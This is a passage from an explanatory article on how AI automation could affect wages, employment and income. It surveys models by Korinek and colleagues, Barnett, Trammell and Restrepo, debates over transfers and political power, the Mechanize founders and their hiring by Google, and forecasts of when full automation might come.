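If the return on capital did not change, workers would receive the whole productivity gain, as in Caselli and Manning's theorem, and wages would rise by about 5.5 percent. But AI increases the demand for capital faster than investors supply it. In the worked example, the rental price of capital rises by 4.6 percent, and wages rise by only 1.9 percent.

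Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent increase in its rental price. If capital grew by only 1 percent, the average wage would be 1.6 percent lower than without AI in the substantial scenario and 9.2 percent lower in the extreme one. If capital were unlimited at an unchanged return, the average wage would be 5.6 percent higher in the substantial scenario and 30 percent higher in the extreme one. They say that the 3 percent figure is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply, but justify it on the grounds that AI companies raise money worldwide and can build computing capacity in a year or two. The rise in the average wage therefore depends on an assumption that favors workers, and shortages of chips or electricity could turn the rise into a fall.

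### Lower pay or fewer jobs

In the extreme scenario, the average wage rises by 9.7 percent, but this average includes only people who still have jobs. About 8 percent fewer people work than without AI, so total labor income hardly changes.

How those losses divide between pay and jobs depends on how fast wages adjust. In the main version of the extreme scenario, the cognitive wage moves halfway each year toward the level that would keep everyone employed. If wages adjusted immediately, cognitive workers would earn 42 percent less than without AI, but only 2.6 percent of them would be unemployed. If wages were very rigid, those still employed would earn 2.8 percent more, and 24 percent would be unemployed.

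The one-third raise for other workers is somewhat doubtful because it depends on the authors' assumption that robots won't take over much physical work before 2030. The model also assumes that an accountant who becomes an electrician earns the full electrician's wage from the first day, so it understates what displaced workers lose.

In the extreme scenario, the economy gains almost three times as much as cognitive workers lose. A transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would restore their income and leave everyone else more than 20 percent better off. With a less capable AI, much less of the gain could remain after compensating them. Korinek and colleagues also try a case with the substantial scenario's productivity gains, the extreme scenario's displacement and a slow supply of capital. GDP rises by 7.2 percent, but compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the gain.

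### Why growth is slower than in GATE

The two models' growth projections differ less at similar levels of automation than their headline figures do. In the extreme scenario, AI performs 30 percent of all work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15.4 percent a year. GATE projects growth above 20 percent at 30 percent automation by default, but 12 percent at 40 percent automation when all its frictions are included.

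Different assumptions about complementarity explain little of the remaining gap, since Korinek and colleagues' elasticity of 0.5 is close to GATE's 0.6. The gain from each automated task matters more. In the extreme scenario, AI cuts the cost of a task by about 55 percent, while in GATE the number of digital workers per task can keep growing. At GATE's elasticity, cutting the cost of 30 percent of tasks by 55 percent would make total labor input about a fifth cheaper, compared with 60 percent cheaper if those tasks became free.

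GATE's planner also devotes far more of the economy to AI from the start and eventually automates physical work. Korinek and colleagues end their simulations in 2030 largely because they do not model robotics.

Research adds little to growth in their scenarios. Even in the extreme one, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than without AI, because its growth responds slowly to additional research. They treat AI's improvement as an input to the model, so research cannot speed up automation, whereas in GATE research on chips and software does. They therefore think their estimate of the research effect is probably a lower bound.

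### Public expectations and the data so far

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. The median respondent expected AI to match skilled professionals by 2030 in six of eight tasks, which ranged from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. The median respondent also expected people to use AI for 40 percent of what it can do, and a displaced worker to need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation. The researchers ran each respondent's answers through the model and got median results of 8.6 percent more GDP and 4.6 percent unemployment, close to the substantial scenario.

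Respondents did not forecast those outcomes themselves, and only 3,259 answered all the questions needed for the calculation. Many seemed to expect AI to change other people's work more than their own. Among cognitive workers, the median answers about the eight tasks implied that AI could do 71 percent of knowledge work by 2030, but the median estimate for their own working hours was 27 percent.

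US employment data cannot yet distinguish between the three scenarios. The small effects that Carollo, Crane and colleagues found are consistent with all of them. The scenarios use the 2025 Current Population Survey as their baseline, with unemployment at 3.8 percent overall and 2.9 percent among cognitive workers. They start from the estimate that in mid-2026 AI could help with 14 percent of tasks and people used it for a tenth of that work, or 1.4 percent of all work. By the same formula as before, that much use would have raised productivity by only about 0.3 percent.

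Korinek and colleagues say the small effects so far could mean that AI's economic impact will stay modest or that the economy is at the very beginning of a much larger change. Almost all of the difference between their scenarios appears after 2027, and they expect the data to become more informative within a year or two. Unemployment among cognitive workers would be especially useful to track, since in 2030 it is still 2.9 percent in the modest scenario but almost 18 percent in the extreme one.

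## What human work would pay after full automation, and what people would live on

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) argues that if AGI could replace people in all work, including physical tasks and any new tasks that appear later, human work could pay less than a person needs to stay alive. He wrote this a few months before he co-founded Mechanize.

### Too many workers, too little land

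Barnett treats AI systems as additional workers. Suppose, for illustration, that output is

Y = A · L^0.6 · K^0.3 · W^0.1

where L is the labor of people and AI together, K is capital, W is land and A is productivity. The wage is the marginal product of labor, 0.6 · Y/L. If labor and capital both grow a thousandfold on the same land, output grows only about 500-fold, so the wage halves unless productivity doubles.

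Wages fall much further if AI workers multiply faster than the factories and roads they need. In the same example, a thousandfold increase in labor alone cuts the wage by 94 percent. Barnett thinks something like this could happen for a time, because the world's computing capacity doubles every few years, while doubling the US railroad network would be a huge project.

AI could also speed up research, and Barnett expects the resulting productivity gains to support wages for many years, perhaps well after AGI arrives. But he does not think these gains can continue forever. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, each additional AI worker lowers the wage. Before the Industrial Revolution, hunger shrank the workforce when wages fell below subsistence,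 which kept wages from falling further. AI workers need only energy and hardware, so their numbers could keep growing.

In the example, scarce land alone lowers wages slowly. Labor and capital would have to grow about 600 quadrillion times to cut a wage from $60,000 to $1,000 with no change in productivity. Wages fall much faster relative to land rents. After the thousandfold expansion, an hour's pay rents a thousandth as much land as before, however productive the economy has become, because productivity raises rents and wages by the same proportion. Food could therefore become unaffordable long before most other goods, especially if data centers and solar farms compete for the same land.

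Barnett put the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about 1 in 3 before 2045 and 2 in 3 before 2125. He guessed these figures rather than deriving them from the equations. He allowed for laws that protect human jobs, customers who prefer human workers, and a period in which nobody trusts AI with important decisions.

### Three cents an hour

People would still have a comparative advantage in something, but the terms of trade could be very poor. Suppose an hour of AI time costs 60 cents and produces either 60 reports or 20 garden designs, while a person needs an hour to produce one of either. The AI gives up three reports for each design it makes and the person gives up only one, so the person has a comparative advantage in garden design. Reports sell for 1 cent and designs for 3 cents, so the person earns 3 cents an hour designing gardens instead of 1 cent writing reports. Comparative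 advantage guarantees that trade is better than no trade but, as Barnett points out, not that the proceeds will buy enough food.

An economy could produce a great deal while its workers could not afford to eat, because the people who buy its output need not be workers. In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht describes the buyers as a shrinking group of capital owners and others with a stake in the AI economy. Barnett expects most people to live on investments, government welfare and charity rather than starve, though he doesn't rule out that they could lose their wealth through expropriation or revolution.

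### Cheap robots and cheap equipment

The economist Philip Trammell argues in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* that full automation alone would not necessarily lower wages. In nearly every model, it greatly raises output and greatly reduces labor's share of output, and the effect on wages depends on which change is larger. Trammell analyzes this in an economy with one kind of worker and one kind of capital, where the capital stock grows very large.

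| If all inputs double, output | People still complement machines a little | Machines replace people perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| less than doubles | Unclear | Wages fall |
| doubles | Wages rise | Unclear |
| more than doubles | Wages rise | Wages rise |

Barnett's argument belongs in the top right corner, where land or another fixed factor limits output. Trammell considers the middle row a reasonable approximation for an economy near its current size, because natural resources account for a small share of spending.

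If robots can perfectly replace workers, as in that row, the wage depends on the price of a robot relative to other equipment. A worker who produces $100,000 a year with $400,000 of equipment earns $60,000 if the equipment's owners receive a 10 percent annual return. By Trammell's formula, a $300,000 robot that can do the same job lowers that wage to about $45,500 if the price of other equipment doesn't change. The robots need equipment too, which raises the return on capital to 15 percent and lowers wages. If the price of other equipment instead falls by three quarters, the wage rises to about $79,000, with the robot still at $300,000.

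Trammell also objects to the low wage at which Korinek and Suh's economy settles. That wage depends on which parameter they hold fixed as machines become perfect substitutes for people, and Trammell writes that he confirmed with Korinek that nothing in particular justifies their choice. If replacing one unit of labor in their calibrated economy took three units of capital instead of one, the wage after full automation would be 1.5 instead of 0.5, slightly above its starting level. The finding that the wage ends up at what a machine would earn is much firmer than the estimate of how low that wage is.

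Wages can still fall without a shortage of land. If production by machines alone improves much faster than the tools that people use, investors will move their capital out of those tools, and wages will fall toward zero. Barnett commented on Trammell's essay that its conditions for falling wages were almost exactly his own, and that he found them fairly plausible in the long run. Trammell replied that he might be the more pessimistic of the two because of this movement of capital. They therefore disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest.

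### The price of a replacement

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, argues that wages are limited by the cost of the computing power needed to replace a worker. Restrepo assumes that computers can do any work at some finite cost, using robots for physical work, and that computing capacity keeps growing. If replacing an hour of a nurse's work takes $40 worth of computing, the nurse can earn up to $40 an hour. The wage does not fall to zero, because the computing power has other valuable uses.

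Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or crafts, which need not. In his account, computers eventually take over all the bottleneck work. People may keep some of the supplementary work, but only because it pays too little to be worth automating.

Labor's share of income falls to zero even though wages do not. That share cannot exceed people's share of all computing capacity, where each person counts as the computing capacity needed to replace them. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain and 10^21 for all the world's computers. At the lower estimate, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the capacity of those computers, so the ceiling would fall to one half only after the computers' capacity grew 80,000-fold. Restrepo also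 cites a long-run limit of 10^54, at which people's share would be negligible.

Restrepo is more optimistic than Barnett about total wages. In his model, they never fall below their level before AGI, because workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they did before. Competitive employers outside the zone must therefore pay them at least what they could earn there. He acknowledges that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for other scarce resources, though he expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy.

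He also starts from an economy with no computing capital, whereas today's workers depend on a lot of equipment. In the robot example, a zone that rented its equipment at the new 15 percent return would pay $61,000 per worker and have only $39,000 left for wages, less than employers outside would pay. If its members owned the equipment, they would keep the whole $100,000. Restrepo adds that wages and the income from land and other scarce inputs would still rise in total. People as a group would be better off, but those who own nothing besides their ability to work might not be.

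The path to this outcome may be smooth or abrupt. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise during the transition. If computing power is plentiful and firms are waiting for better software, each breakthrough can cut some workers' pay at once, while workers whose skills are still scarce earn large temporary premiums.

### A taste for human performers

These models assume that customers do not care who does the work. For a concert they may well care, even if a robot could play every note. Trammell takes up this possibility in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), which starts with a case in which a mild preference for human work is enough to raise labor's share. Satisfaction from machine-made goods K and human services L is

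u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L).

Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction, and human services, such as performances, only one. But each additional unit of either adds less satisfaction, and only machine-made goods become more plentiful, so people in this economy would eventually spend nearly all their money on human services. With the quantity of human services (L) fixed at 1, their share of spending is 9 percent when the quantity of machine-made goods (K) is 1, 52 percent when K is 5, and 99 percent when K is 10.

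Trammell nevertheless expects the labor share to approach zero. One reason is that a concert takes up an evening, and as the alternatives improve, people will be less willing to give up that evening, even for a free concert. Other things, such as natural resources, weapons and lawsuits, may also stay scarce or keep absorbing money. And inventors keep finding new uses for capital. Coca-Cola's original drink had more than half of the US soda market in 1940 and has less than 20 percent today, because other companies kept bringing out new sodas, which didn't have to be perfect copies of Coke.

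The soda comparison is suggestive, but Coke never had the appeal of a person. Trammell grants that people might still prefer to watch Lionel Messi or Magnus Carlsen however much money went into the alternatives. To sustain labor's share of income, that appeal would have to extend well beyond entertainment, since wages in US arts, entertainment and recreation are less than 0.6 percent of GDP. Even a healthy labor share would do little for a typical worker if a few stars earned most of the money. Trammell takes no firm position on whether wages would rise or fall.

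### Living on capital and transfers

If wages collapse, most people will need another source of income. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) accept that wages will collapse but argue that most people will still be far better off. They compare the change to the end of child labor, when families that had grown richer through mechanization no longer needed their children's pay. Six months earlier, at the launch of Mechanize, Besiroglu had instead said that wages would rise because people would be "more valuable in complementary roles that AI cannot perform" (reported by Dyos). That may hold under partial automation, but full automation leaves no roles that AI cannot perform.

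Barnett and colleagues expect even small savings to provide a comfortable retirement. Korinek and Suh's calibrated model gives this some support. In it, the return on capital after depreciation rises from 6 to 40 percent, so savings of $50,000 that earned $3,000 a year would earn $20,000. But if minerals are scarce, the return eventually falls to 4 percent, and the same savings earn $2,000. A household with no savings would have no investment income in either case.

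The founders expect those households to live on government transfers, funded by what they call a very conservative tenfold increase in GDP. If US tax revenue rose in proportion, they write, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. For about 270 million adults, that comes to $40 trillion, or roughly 13 percent of a GDP ten times today's. An economy that size could afford the payments, but tax revenue may not keep up with GDP, because payroll taxes on wages fund most of Social Security and wages have collapsed in this scenario. Congress would have to tax capital instead.

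Wages could also collapse well before output grows much. The founders say that people cannot lose most jobs to machines without massive gains in GDP. But in Korinek and Suh's example with a fixed capital stock, output has risen by only 31 percent when wages finish collapsing, and workers have lost almost two thirds of their pay. Even at the model's long-run growth rate of 18 percent a year, output would need about 12 more years to reach ten times its starting level. Transfers could still replace the lost wages during those years, but at a much higher share of GDP than the founders' figures imply.

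The founders think humanity could be in the position of Qatar's citizens, with trillions of digital workers in place of the country's migrants. Migrants make up about 94 percent of Qatar's workforce, while citizens can retire at 50 on a pension of at least $5,700 a month. Qatar shows that people can live very well on wealth that others produce, but much of that wealth comes from natural gas, which the state controls, and the state reserves most benefits for its citizens. A country without its own AI companies or data centers might have little to tax, and the founders limit their reassurance about people without capital to citizens of high-income democracies.

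### Voters nobody needs to employ

The founders' best historical evidence is that social spending in developed countries has grown from less than 10 percent of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 percent today. They also argue that if the rich had as much political power as people think, they would have abolished progressive taxes long ago.

Leicht doubts that this trend would survive full automation. Over the same century, owners needed workers, who could strike, and most taxpayers could imagine needing help themselves. Leicht expects welfare systems to keep working for some time out of habit, then to erode as owners of capital come to see everyone else as freeloaders. By then people would have lost the leverage to reverse the cuts. He cites recent US cuts to foreign aid as evidence that even small sums are at risk when the recipients have no power over the people who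 pay.

Unlike foreign aid recipients, however, American workers could still vote in US elections after losing their jobs. Leicht thinks voting might also lose its force without the threat of strikes or boycotts. He concedes that the rise in social spending is hard to dismiss, since it continued even as armies became smaller and more technological and governments depended less on mass conscription. Trammell suggests that redistribution might even increase, because high taxes can discourage people, but not robots, from working. Nobody has observed a democracy in which most voters have no economically valuable work, so the historical trend is weak evidence for either side.

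Mechanize's founders also have a commercial interest in the question. The company sells training environments to AI developers, so far mainly for software engineering. At its launch, Barnett and colleagues described its potential market as the $60 trillion that workers worldwide earn each year. If their forecast of collapsing wages is right, the work people do today would sell for far less. Holly Elmore, the head of the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor to the cause of keeping the world safe from powerful AI.

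In August 2026, Dina reported in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026) that Google was negotiating a deal with Mechanize to improve Google's coding models. Sina reported in *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) that Google completed the hiring deal in September and that Besiroglu had worked at Google DeepMind, its AI division, since August.

### Dates for full automation

The founders have disagreed about how soon this might happen. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Barnett expected AI to transform the economy within 10 to 15 years, while Erdil thought it would take 30 to 35 years or more. So Barnett's 1-in-3 chance of wages below subsistence by 2045 leaves a considerable chance that AGI will have arrived and human work will still pay a living wage. When Besiroglu and Erdil launched Mechanize in April 2025, they talked with Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster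 who had invested in the company, about AGI being another three decades away.

Erdil, who now also works at Google DeepMind, has since moved his estimate for full automation forward, to a median date of 2040 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). He gives about a 20 percent chance that AI will improve itself so quickly that it surpasses every human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts that chance above 50 percent. Automation of physical work is further behind. Erdil expects that in 2027 robots will be able to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

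AI researchers surveyed by Katja Grace and colleagues gave a much later median date for the full automation of labor, soon after 2100. The survey, which Forethought cites, was published in 2025 and predates the past year's progress, including the work that led Erdil's co-panelist to expect superintelligence in 2027. If Erdil's median is right, someone who is 45 today will be 59 when machines can do every job, three years short of the earliest age for a US retirement pension.
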